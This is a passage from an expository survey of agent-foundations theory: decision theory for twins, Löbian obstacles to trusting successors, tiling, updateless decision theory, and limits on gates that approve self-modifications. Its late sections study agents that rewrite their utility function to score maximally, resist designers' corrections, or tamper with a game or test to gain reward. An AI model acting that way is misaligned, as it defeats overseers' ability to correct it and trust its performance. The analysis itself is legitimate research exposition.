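An agent usually has to learn how similar another agent is to itself. Meulemans and colleagues consider two agents that play the dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round's reward, so fear of retaliation gives neither a reason to cooperate. Each starts by assigning probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy of itself and $1-\alpha$ to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior. The agents are in fact copies, though they don't know it, so they always make the same move.

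Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy defects in the first $k$ rounds if its opponent does too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has predicted the history with probability $m_k$, since one draw settles both players' moves. The other hypothesis has predicted it with probability $m_k^2$. The probability that the other player is a copy is now

$$\beta_k = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

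If the other player is a copy, it will certainly make the same move as the agent, and if it isn't, the agent's move gives no evidence of what it will do. The difference $s - t$ therefore equals $\beta_k$, and the agent cooperates when $\beta_k$ exceeds one half.

For example, let $\alpha$ be 0.2, and let $m_k$ be 0.5 after one round, 0.3 after two and 0.2 after three. The probability of a copy rises from 0.2 to about 0.33, 0.45 and then 0.56. The agents defect three times and then cooperate forever. Mutual defection leads to cooperation because each further match, whether in defection or cooperation, makes a copy more likely.

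Whether the agents ever stop defecting depends on the prior. Suppose that $m_k$ levels off at 0.1 because a tenth of the prior is on policies that always defect against a defector. If $\alpha$ is below about 0.09, $\beta_k$ never reaches one half and the agents defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large $\alpha$ on grounds of simplicity, since a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

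### Embedded equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues define equilibria for agents that, unlike the players in a Nash equilibrium, don't assume that the others' strategies would stay fixed if they changed their own. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, two conditions hold for every agent:

- Its policy is the best one according to its beliefs about whole universes, with each action's value calculated evidentially.
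- Its beliefs give the correct probability to every history that can occur when all the agents follow their policies.

Mutual cooperation between twins can meet both conditions. Each agent believes the other will cooperate if and only if it cooperates itself, so its best policy is to cooperate. Since both cooperate, nothing contradicts the belief.

The main theorem concerns agents who repeat a known game forever and see one another's moves. If each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth and give every possible history positive probability, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a time after which, with probability greater than $1-\varepsilon$, the agents are playing a subjective embedded equilibrium in which their beliefs are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. If an agent believes its own policy is independent of everyone else's, the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's earlier theorem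 about Nash equilibria.

Requiring every history to have positive probability avoids a division by zero, but the problem returns in the limit where both agents are certain to cooperate. The probability of the twin's move given that the agent defects is then zero divided by zero. Meulemans and colleagues define it as the limit of its values under a sequence of less certain beliefs. In their example, both cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. Given that the agent defects, the twin always defects too, so defection is worth 1 and the agent prefers to cooperate.

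But a different sequence has the same limit, certain mutual cooperation. In this sequence, both cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the agent alone defects with probability $\varepsilon$. The twin always cooperates when the agent defects, so defection is worth 3. Since both sequences have the same limit, what the agents actually do doesn't determine what would have followed if one of them had defected.

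In a stricter version, the embedded equilibrium, all the agents share one rule for what would have followed from an action not taken. The rule comes from a distribution over allowed universes. This distribution may reflect kinship between animals or a designer's decision to train a program against itself. Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium under a suitable distribution, though it is never a Nash equilibrium. If agents in the repeated game all start with the same prior, their play comes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

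The guarantee rules out almost nothing when agents don't know the game's rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment, any set of deterministic policies belongs to some subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent need only believe that departing from its policy would be disastrous, like the players who never broke their patterns in Matching Pennies. In this wider setting, an ordinary Bayesian agent can also learn to cooperate with its twin by adopting the false hypothesis that its environment copies its move. It behaves just like the embedded agent, but it believes its cooperation causes the twin's, whereas the embedded agent takes its own cooperation as evidence of the twin's.

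### The causal objection

Causal decision theorists such as David Lewis and James Joyce accept that an agent's cooperation may be good news about its twin, but deny that this is a reason to cooperate. The twin's move doesn't depend causally on the agent's, and whatever the twin does, the agent gets 1 more by defecting. Lewis called the alternative "an irrational policy of managing the news".

Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which this policy is expensive. An agent that trades shares believes there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its code, finds out whether the scandal will happen. The researcher then sends the agent a message asking for 100 million dollars, but only in two cases:

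- There is no scandal, and the agent would pay on receiving the message.
- There is a scandal, and the agent would refuse.

The message explains all this. Given that it has received the message, an evidential agent reasons that if it pays there is no scandal and it loses 100 million, and if it refuses there is a scandal and it loses 150 million. So it pays. But paying does nothing to prevent the scandal. An agent that would pay receives the message in 99.6 per cent of cases, and its expected loss in millions is

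$$0.996 \times 100 + 0.004 \times 150 = 100.2.$$

An agent that would refuse loses only $0.004 \times 150 = 0.6$. Defenders of evidential decision theory have argued that an agent with enough self-knowledge won't choose an action just because it would be good news, but Soares and Fallenstein maintain that this defence fails here.

They nevertheless reject the causal answer in the twin case. A causal agent that considers defecting while its exact copy cooperates is considering something impossible, since the same program would have to give two different outputs. Meulemans and colleagues add that classical game theory also makes a counterfactual assumption, that the other players' policies would stay fixed if one player deviated. This assumption may be wrong for closely related agents.

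Part of the disagreement is about what the chooser controls. Soares and Fallenstein agree that someone who could reprogram one of the two copies just before the game should make it defect. But someone writing the program that both copies will run should make it cooperate. The agent is itself one of the copies, and the description of the game doesn't settle whether its choice is more like reprogramming one copy or writing the program for both.

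The twin case therefore favours an agent that includes itself among its hypotheses, at least for anyone who accepts that the agent's choice settles what the program does. It also shows that an agent can cooperate with another because they are similar, without having the other's source code. The message about the scandal counts against the same agent, because a prior over universes doesn't by itself distinguish a copy of the agent from a fact that is merely correlated with its behaviour. Levi's ban on self-prediction doesn't decide between the evidential and causal answers, because it allows the conditional probabilities that the evidential calculation needs.

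### What an agreed account would have to deliver

Soares and Fallenstein propose that the agent should ask what would happen if its decision algorithm had a different output everywhere it runs. This gives the answers they want in both cases. If the algorithm outputs "cooperate", both twins cooperate. If it outputs "refuse", the researcher's prediction changes too but the scandal does not, so the agent refuses. This is called a logical counterfactual because the supposed change is in the result of a computation rather than a physical event.

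Making the proposal precise would require a way to find every place where the algorithm runs. The twin's program might be written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. It might also copy the agent's move 80 per cent of the time and do the opposite otherwise, so that its move depends partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance. Programs that never refer to the agent but act on a rough model of it are harder still to account for. An account has to specify how much each program's behaviour would change if the agent chose differently.

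The account also has to handle impossible suppositions without implying every statement. A deterministic program has only one possible output, so supposing a different one contradicts a mathematical truth. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, which is how taking the ten-dollar bill came to imply getting nothing. Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions counterpossibles. The account would have to specify which laws of logic to suspend and which other mathematical facts change as a result. It should imply that the ten-dollar bill is worth 10 however complicated the universe's code is, and that stepping onto the bridge would not make arithmetic inconsistent.

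Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that a satisfactory account exists, or even that the questions are meaningful. Demski and Garrabrant consider that there may be no correct counterfactuals, and that the puzzle may come from how people set up decision problems. An outsider can easily see that the agent should take the ten by imagining different agents in the problem and comparing the results. But the outsider must first divide the universe into an agent and a world with a gap for it, a division the agent doesn't start with.

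Demski and Garrabrant don't think this removes the mystery, because people do reliably take the ten. Someone who knows she will take it may have only an absurd idea of what taking the five would involve, such as that she would have to be blind. This does her no harm, since it counts against the worse option. The formal agent has an equally absurd idea about the better option, and nobody has yet explained in general what keeps people from making the same mistake.

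## Whether an agent can trust its later self

An agent that builds a successor or rewrites its own code has to judge choices that a later agent will make. It usually can't list those choices in advance, because the later agent will know more or think faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff therefore proposed in 2013 that a theory of trust must allow for an agent that can't predict what the later one will do. They called this the Vingean principle. The earlier agent has to rely on general facts about how the later one decides.

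### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that take an action only if they can prove that it leads to their goal. Suppose such an agent has a goal $G$ and proves things in a theory $T_1$. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with a theory $T_2$. Let $b \to G$ mean "if the successor does $b$, then $G$ holds", and let $\Box_2$ mean "$T_2$ proves".

1. To build the successor, the first agent needs a proof in $T_1$ that $G$ will hold whatever the successor does.
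2. It knows the successor's rule, so it can prove that the successor will do $b$ only if $\Box_2(b \to G)$.
3. To conclude that $G$ will hold, it also needs $\Box_2(b \to G) \to (b \to G)$ for every action $b$ open to the successor.
4. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the same theory, then by Löb's theorem $T_1$ proves this formula only for the actions for which it already proves $b \to G$.

Suppose an agent has a successor that reasons as it does. The agent would accept any particular proof the successor showed it, but it can't accept the successor's proofs in advance. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, means the agent can approve the successor only after checking every action the successor might take, and an agent that could do that would have little need for a successor.

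An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let $\text{PA}_0$ be Peano Arithmetic, and let $\text{PA}_{n+1}$ be $\text{PA}_n$ plus the axiom "if $\text{PA}_n$ proves $S$, then $S$" for every sentence $S$. An agent that reasons in $\text{PA}_3$ can approve a successor that uses $\text{PA}_2$, which can approve one that uses $\text{PA}_1$, which can approve one that uses $\text{PA}_0$, where the line of successors ends. Starting with a stronger theory makes the line longer, but each generation can still prove less than the one before, even if it has a faster computer.

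Weaver (2013) describes simpler versions of the problem in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*. A machine is allowed to perform some action once it has proved a sentence $A$. It builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved $A$. The machine now knows that $A$ is provable, but it can't infer $A$ from that. It has to get the proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed. The machine can have the same trouble with its own proofs, since it might prove in a page that a proof of $A$ exists when that proof is too long for anyone to write out.

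Both cases are easily repaired by letting the machine act on a proof that $A$ is provable. But this doesn't help if the machine proves "either $A$ is true or $A$ is provable" without being able to tell which. It also doesn't help if the action requires $A(n)$ to be true for every number $n$, and the machine has proved only that each $A(n)$ is provable. Weaver shows that for every consistent theory of this kind, there are statements $A(n)$ such that the theory can prove that each is provable, but not that all are true. For example, let $A(n)$ be "$n$ is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". The theory can prove that every $A(n)$ is provable, because if $n$ is not the code of such a proof, a finite check confirms it, and if $n$ is, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. But if the theory could prove that every $A(n)$ is true, it would prove its own consistency, which no consistent theory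 of this kind can do.

### The procrastination paradox

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes what can go wrong when an agent simply trusts its successors. There is one agent for each time step 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. Each agent can press a button, and each gets 1 if it or any later agent presses it, and 0 otherwise. An agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will.

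Suppose each agent trusts the next one's proofs. Agent 1 reasons that agent 2 will either press the button or leave it alone. Agent 2 will leave it alone only if it has proved that a later agent will press it, and agent 1 trusts that proof. Agent 1 therefore proves that someone after it will press the button in either case, and leaves the button alone. Every other agent reasons the same way, so nobody presses the button, everybody gets 0, and each agent has proved a falsehood.

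With only three agents, the third would have no successor to rely on and would press the button, so the first two would be right not to press it. In the infinite case, no agent is last. The mistake is to use an endless sequence of theories, each of which implies that the next is sound. The sequence of ever weaker theories avoids this because it ends. The paradox also requires that delay not reduce the payoff. If each step of delay reduced it by 1 per cent, agent 1 would get 1 by pressing and at most 0.99 by waiting, so it would press.

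A reflective oracle doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each agent asks the oracle whether there is any chance that a later agent will press the button, and presses it only if the answer is no. A machine that searches for a later agent that presses it will run forever if there is none, and the oracle may treat a machine that runs forever as if it output 1. The oracle can therefore consistently answer "yes" at every step, in which case no agent ever presses the button.

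### Replacing truth with something weaker

Weaver's solution lets the machine act on a weaker notion than truth, called assertibility. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. His axioms allow the machine to infer from $A$ that $A$ is assertible. If "$A$ or $B$" is assertible, then at least one of $A$ and $B$ is, and if every $A(n)$ is assertible, then so is "$A(n)$ holds for every $n$". But no axiom lets the machine infer $A$ from "$A$ is assertible". Weaver adds these axioms to Peano Arithmetic or an extension of it, along with one that makes all the main axioms assertible. The resulting theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible.

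A machine that may act once it has proved that $A$ is assertible can handle all the cases above. If its assistant reports a proof of $A$, the machine infers that $A$ is assertible. If the machine proves "either $A$ is true or $A$ is provable", $A$ is assertible either way. If it proves that every $A(n)$ is provable, it infers that each is assertible, and then that the general statement is. If its successor also acts on assertibility, there is another layer, and the machine can infer only that it is assertible that $A$ is assertible. Weaver counts this as trust too. He proves that if the original axioms are true, no false sentence of arithmetic is assertible at any number of layers.

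Weaver gives up part of ordinary logic as well as the step from "assertible" to "true". The reason is a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "$L$ is not assertible". If $L$ held, it would be assertible by the first axiom, which contradicts $L$, so $L$ is false. In ordinary logic it would follow that $L$ is assertible, and then that a contradiction is assertible too. Weaver avoids this by not assuming that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. The machine can't prove the theorem that makes its new rule safe, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, so the trust has to come from its designer.

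Ahrenbach keeps ordinary logic and gives up the principle that an agent that believes something also believes that it does. Löb's proof uses this principle to get from $\Box B$ to $\Box\Box B$. In the first of his two replacement logics, an agent believes a sentence only if its beliefs leave open that it knows the sentence. In the second, more permissive logic, only the agent's knowledge has to leave this open. In both, an agent can believe something without believing that it does. That may be realistic for people, but it fits poorly with a program that stores its beliefs in a list it can read.

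Both logics also remain vulnerable to the knower paradox if the agent can form self-referential sentences, as Ahrenbach thinks it should. The paradox can be derived without the principle he drops, using assumptions about knowledge that his logics keep. It doesn't affect the part of his logics that deals with belief, because that part doesn't assume that beliefs are true.

### Trust without proof

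Agents that maximise expected utility don't need to prove that a successor will succeed. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. A logical inductor trusts its later prices, except in paradoxical cases. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Armstrong's observation and says that one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. A set of an agent's properties tiles if earlier versions of the agent trust later ones and so have no motive to change those properties.

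The best-known decision theories fail a related test, reflective consistency, which requires that an agent would not choose to change its own way of deciding. In Vladimir Nesov's "counterfactual mugging", a perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. Before the flip, however, a policy of paying is worth

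$$\tfrac12\times 100-\tfrac12\times 10=45$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that follows either theory and hears about the game early enough will want to turn itself into an agent that pays.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, recommends paying. The original version, UDT 1.0, chooses a response to each observation $o$ separately:

$$\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[u\mid \pi^*(o)=a\bigr].$$

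Here $\pi^*$ is the agent's own policy and $u$ is its utility. The expectation uses the agent's prior, so the agent doesn't take into account that it has actually observed $o$. In 2010 Dai proposed UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl[u\mid \pi^*=\pi\bigr].$$

### A short theorem for UDT 1.1

Demski and colleagues allow some actions to change the agent's responses to other observations. Suppose a robot's policy is to resolder its circuits in the morning so that in the evening it will press a green button instead of a red one. To an observer, it behaves exactly like a robot that only pretends to solder in the morning and has a policy of pressing green in the evening. The second robot's policy is called the effective policy of the first. To find an effective policy, one replaces each self-modifying action with one that looks the same but doesn't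 modify the agent, writes the changed response into the policy, and repeats this until no self-modifying actions are left. Demski and colleagues have to assume that this process always ends in a single policy.

They also assume that the agent's problem is fair, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. A fair environment may punish an agent for walking east, but not for being written in C++. The troll was unfair in this sense, since it blew up the bridge if the agent crossed because of the chicken rule. Some assumption like this is necessary, because an environment could otherwise punish agents just for leaving themselves unchanged.

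Given fairness, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because the corresponding effective policy contains no self-modification and has the same expected utility. The agent might still modify itself when this makes no difference to its expected utility.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 makes all its choices in a single calculation, so no later agent makes a decision that the earlier one has to trust. A real agent also could not work out its response to every possible observation in advance. UDT 1.0 is more promising because it chooses one response at a time and can be uncertain about the others.

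### Red and green buttons

An agent that uses UDT 1.0 sometimes has a good reason to modify itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button. They then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second time, and ask again. The agent gets 10 dollars if it presses green both times, 5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

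If the agent thinks it will press green on the other occasion with probability $g$, pressing green is worth $10g$ dollars and pressing red is worth $5(1-g)$ dollars. It therefore presses red whenever $g$ is below one third. With $g=0.2$, for example, green is worth 2 dollars and red is worth 4. But pressing green the first time and rewiring itself to press green the second time would be worth 10 dollars. An agent using UDT 1.1 doesn't need the rewiring, because it compares whole policies and chooses green for both occasions.

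To prove a theorem for UDT 1.0, Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such problems don't arise. Their coordination assumption is that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its responses also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. The button example violates this assumption because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but pressing green looks worse on each occasion.

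The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent strictly prefers some self-modifying action. Fairness implies that the effective policy is as good as the agent's actual policy. The coordination assumption then implies that the effective policy's response to the same observation must look at least as good as the self-modifying action. That response isn't self-modifying, so the agent can't strictly prefer the self-modifying action.

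Demski and colleagues object that the proof relies too heavily on the coordination assumption. The agent trusts itself because of what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, and the proof doesn't show the agent reasoning about how it makes those decisions.

### What the agent has to know about itself

Their next theorem replaces that assumption with several narrower ones:

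- A self-modifying action changes exactly one response, which must be to a different observation, and it can't force another self-modification.
- Modifying oneself to respond in some way later is worth as much as performing the look-alike action and supposing that one's policy already includes that response.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, although it may not know which actions this will lead to.
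- The agent is certain that the later response that looks best by itself is also part of the best pair of responses, one for now and one for later.
- If the agent supposes only that its later response will be the one from the best pair, without knowing which response that is, it expects at least as much utility as the best pair offers. Demski and colleagues call this "faith in joint argmax".

The proof compares a self-modifying action with the best ordinary one.

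1. The self-modifying action is worth as much as its look-alike together with the later response that it forces.
2. These two are worth no more than the best pair.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, given that the later response will be the one from the best pair.
4. By the assumption about what looks best, that later response is simply the one that UDT 1.0 will choose.
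5. The agent already knows that it will follow UDT 1.0, so supposing this changes nothing. The self-modifying action is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action now.

This agent trusts its later choice without having to predict it, because it knows how it will choose. The result therefore satisfies the Vingean principle. But the result still requires the agent to be certain that what looks best by itself is also best in combination. The buttons violate this coordination assumption too.

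Demski and colleagues consider faith in joint argmax a rather strong assumption. The agent's estimate of its later action's value must be as high as if it already knew what that action would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, examines what happens when the estimate is too low. If it is too low by at most $\varepsilon$, no self-modification looks better than the best ordinary action by more than $\varepsilon$. For the agent to come to trust itself fully, this error must shrink to zero as the agent learns, uniformly over all the modifications it could make.

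### Agents that are still calculating

The proof also gives the agent expectations about its own expectations, which an agent with limited computing time can't always work out. Demski and colleagues hope to use logical induction here, but it is hard to combine with UDT. An updateless agent follows the plans that are best according to its prior. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so an agent that committed to plans based on the first day's prices would be following arbitrary plans.

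Demski and colleagues would like UDT to use new information unless it has a good reason not to. In their example, Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and the agent first sees some practice flips. Suppose that Omega's gift depends on what the agent would have done after seeing the same practice flips. The agent should then use them to estimate the probability $p$ of heads, and pay if

$$100(1-p)>10p,$$

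that is, if $p$ is below 10/11. If the gift instead depends on how likely the agent is to pay over all the practice flips it might have seen, it should pay whatever it saw. Nobody has yet found a way to make UDT treat the results of its own calculations like this. It isn't even clear what would count as an observation. One candidate is the agent's complete list of current prices, but a sentence that describes this list is far longer than any sentence on it.

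Sam Eisenstat has proved a limited tiling theorem for agents that use a logical inductor. Each day the agent takes whichever of two actions has the higher expected utility. The theorem shows that, in the long run, the agent expects to gain nothing by letting some other program make its next few choices, say ten. This holds even after the agent's utility is rescaled to account for later actions mattering less.

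The theorem depends on several restrictions:

- The other program must be one whose actions the agent can quickly compute in advance. The Vingean principle was meant to cover programs that the agent can't simulate.
- The number of choices it hands over must stay fixed. The proof goes through them one at a time, and each step introduces an error that vanishes only in the long run. Ten such errors vanish together, but a number of errors that grows every day might not.
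- Utility must depend only on the actions themselves. This settles what would have followed from any action the agent didn't take, and it excludes twins, Omega and anyone else who predicts the agent.
- The agent must value "whichever action I choose" as highly as the specific action it chooses, even if its last few actions had been different. Suppose the environment predicts the agent's action and pays 1 only for the other one. The agent then expects 0 from whatever it chooses but about ½ from each particular action.

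### Whether a rational agent keeps its goals

So far the agent's goals have stayed the same. Steve Omohundro (2008) made an influential argument that they usually will, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions also pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) tests this argument in a model where each action affects the world and also selects the agent's policy or utility function for the next step.

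There are three ways for such an agent to value an action. Let $u_t$ be its present utility function, $\pi$ its present policy, and $u_{t+1}$ and $\pi_{t+1}$ the ones it will have next. The number $\gamma$, which is less than 1, reduces the weight of later steps, and $V$ is the value of everything after the present step:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_{t+1}+\gamma V^{\pi}\bigr]\\
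\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_{t}+\gamma V^{\pi}\bigr]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_{t}+\gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their present utility function. An ignorant agent assumes that it will keep following its present policy, while a realistic agent takes into account that a modified version of itself will act differently.

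In an example by Everitt and colleagues, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. To add some numbers, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and good play earns 0.6 a step. If the agent changed its utility function, it would stop trying and earn only 0.1 a step from the next step on.

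| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

Everitt and colleagues prove this pattern is general. For a hedonistic agent, it is always optimal to adopt a utility function that gives every situation the highest score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage itself by accident. Dualist agents are typically ignorant, because they assume nothing they do can affect them. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then in the situations it actually reaches, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good by its original utility function. A later policy may still be bad in situations that never arise.

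So Omohundro's argument holds only for realistic agents. An agent can consistently maximise expected utility in either of the other senses and still lose its goal. The argument works only if the agent foresees what a change would do and judges the result by its present goals, and the verbal version took both conditions for granted. The realistic formula includes both, and Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is therefore "nearly tautological".

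Preserving the original goal isn't always desirable. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the agent to learn its goals over time, it may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove an exploration rule such as Thompson sampling, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. The theorem also doesn't rule out all cheating. The chess player won't change its utility function, but it might still change the chess program to get high rewards without winning.

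### Approving updates automatically

The model assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any program could reliably judge modifications. In their model, agents are programs, and a gate decides whether to replace program $p$ with program $q$. A program's true score is 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate is sound if it accepts only replacements that raise the true score, and complete if it accepts every such replacement.

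Moser and colleagues prove that no gate is both sound and complete. Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a program $q$ that runs the gate on the proposal to replace $p$ with $q$, outputs 0 if the gate accepts, and outputs 1 if it rejects. If the gate accepts $q$, it has accepted a program no better than $p$, and if it rejects $q$, it has rejected an improvement. This is the agent $D$ again, with a gate in place of the forecaster. The theorem has exact assumptions:

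- The gate is a program that reaches a decision on every pair of programs in a finite time.
- The score depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written, and some program scores higher than another. The simple score above can be replaced by any other that meets this condition.
- A candidate may be any program, including one that runs the gate, and there is no limit on its running time.
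- The gate must be right about every pair.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is close to Rice's theorem, the classical result that no program can decide any nontrivial question about what programs compute. Their second theorem concerns an easier task. A searcher sees the code of a program that generates proposals, and only has to find one improvement if there is any. Suppose the first proposal outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise, and every other proposal is $p$. The searcher then fails whether or not it picks the first proposal. Moser and colleagues have checked both theorems in Lean.

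Adding randomness to the gate doesn't get around the theorems. If a gate that flips coins always halted and was wrong at most a third of the time on each pair, a deterministic program could simulate every sequence of flips and take the majority verdict. That program would be sound and complete, which the theorems rule out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to find a candidate that defeats it, but such a candidate still exists. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person.

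As with Scriven's avoider, the order of "for every" and "there is" matters. Every gate has some candidate that defeats it, but no single candidate defeats every gate, because a gate can have the right answer about any one pair built in. The result doesn't show how often a gate would meet such a candidate. It also doesn't conflict with the tiling theorems, because they show only that an agent has no reason to change, and a gate that rejects every update is sound.

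A more useful sound gate accepts only updates that come with a proof of improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code on this principle. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many improvements. Proving that $q$ improves on $p$ requires proving that $p$ scores 0, which may mean proving that $p$ never halts, and no sound proof system can prove every true statement of that kind.

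Limits on running time remove the impossibility. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within 1,000 steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of candidates. The gate can then run every candidate for 1,000 steps and never make a mistake about this time-limited score. A candidate can no longer defeat the gate by running it, because the gate takes more than the 1,000 steps the candidate has.

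But the limited score can rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues describe a program that solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly to count, so its limited score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the program solve one of these tasks quickly and fail another altogether. This raises the limited score by 1, so the gate accepts the update, but it lowers the true score by 1. After five updates both scores are 5. This happens even though no candidate refers to the gate and no one is trying to deceive it. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, but nobody knows how quickly such losses could build up if the program that proposes updates adapted to the test schedule.

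## What the theorems say about real agents

A theorem applies to anything that meets its assumptions. Moser and colleagues' result about gates covers every program that returns a verdict on all pairs of programs, including programs that could run today. Many of the other results are about agents that nobody can build. Reflective AIXI needs an oracle, and a logical inductor's guarantees hold only after a delay that no program can compute. People, animals and present-day AI systems don't meet those assumptions exactly, so it is unclear what the results imply about them.

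This is a dispute about method in agent foundations, the field that tries to work out mathematically what an agent is and how it can reason about itself. The field includes MIRI's work on embedded agents, as well as work on logical induction and tiling. Many of its researchers hope to make future AI systems safe, but they mostly prove theorems rather than run experiments.

### Looking for the right mathematical objects

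Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, places the field somewhere between mathematics and science. He wants to understand something real, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical. Agents could be made of neurons or transistors, so he expects a theory of agents not to depend on the material. He thinks researchers are still looking for the right mathematical objects to prove theorems about.

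Altair has two reasons for not running experiments. One is that the very powerful artificial agents he worries about don't exist yet, and building one just to study it could be fatal. The other is that he doesn't think a lack of data is holding researchers back. Physicists observe phenomena and look for the laws behind them, but Altair argues that with AI systems people already know the laws, namely the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and need to work out which phenomena will follow.

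Altair's main precedent is the theory of computation. Once mathematicians had a good definition of computation, they could prove what computers can and can't do without examining any machine. Researchers also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer. He adds that Alan Turing developed his theory in order to build better computers. Commenters objected that Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure mathematics and that his practical work came later. If they are right, the precedent shows that pure mathematics can prove useful, but not that people who set out to find useful mathematics will succeed.

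A more modest defence is that the theorems make researchers less confused. *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* distinguishes two uses of mathematics. Modelling means making predictions from a simplified description of a real system. "Scrying", named after the practice of gazing into a mirror or glass to learn about something else, means studying one problem closely, hoping to get ideas about another. MIRI studied Löb's theorem and logical induction in this second way, to become less confused about embedded agency, and did not plan to build the results directly into a machine. For example, an agent that chooses between five and ten dollars by searching for proofs has no practical use, but studying it showed that "if I took the ten" needs a meaning that ordinary logic doesn't supply.

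It is hard to tell whether work of this kind is succeeding. We can test a model by its predictions, but nobody has a theory of when studying one thing will produce good ideas about another. The post also warns of "nerdsnipe", when a problem is so interesting that people forget why they were studying it. At a conference on mathematics for AI safety, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone's plan was blocked by an unsolved mathematical problem. According to the post, nobody there could explain how they would get to safe AI even with a machine that supplied proofs on demand.

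One reader replied that people usually expect a famous open problem to require a new theory. They turn out to be wrong if someone solves it with standard techniques. This matters more now that AI has made proofs easy to produce. The post's author expects little benefit from just learning which of their own conjectures are true, because the ideas for the next conjectures come from the proofs.

New verbal theories show the need for formal work most clearly, because they can still have the old gaps. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* proposes that large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text by predicting it, are agents whose actions are a type of belief. Roughly, an action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true if the agent holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because the speaker will grab the glass whenever she believes she will. This resembles Joyce's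 account of intention.

For the obedient agent, which did whatever a forecast named, both "I go left" and "I go right" would come true if the agent believed them, so both count as actions. The definition doesn't determine which one the agent will believe. The post suggests that built-in biases towards certain beliefs could explain an agent's long-term goals, and such biases might also settle this choice. But the post acknowledges that the theory still lacks a full mathematical model, and it leaves open how to resolve the circularity when parts of a predictor predict one another.

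### Whether limited agents have an elegant theory

Some of the doubts come from inside the field. Cole Wyeth, who co-authored several of the papers on AIXI, wrote *We are confused about agency* about the phrase in its title, which researchers often use to argue for delaying AI until they have done more mathematics. The phrase implies that they lack even the right concepts. Wyeth is about 65 per cent confident that this is wrong, because probability theory, economics, learning theory and other fields already supply most of the concepts.

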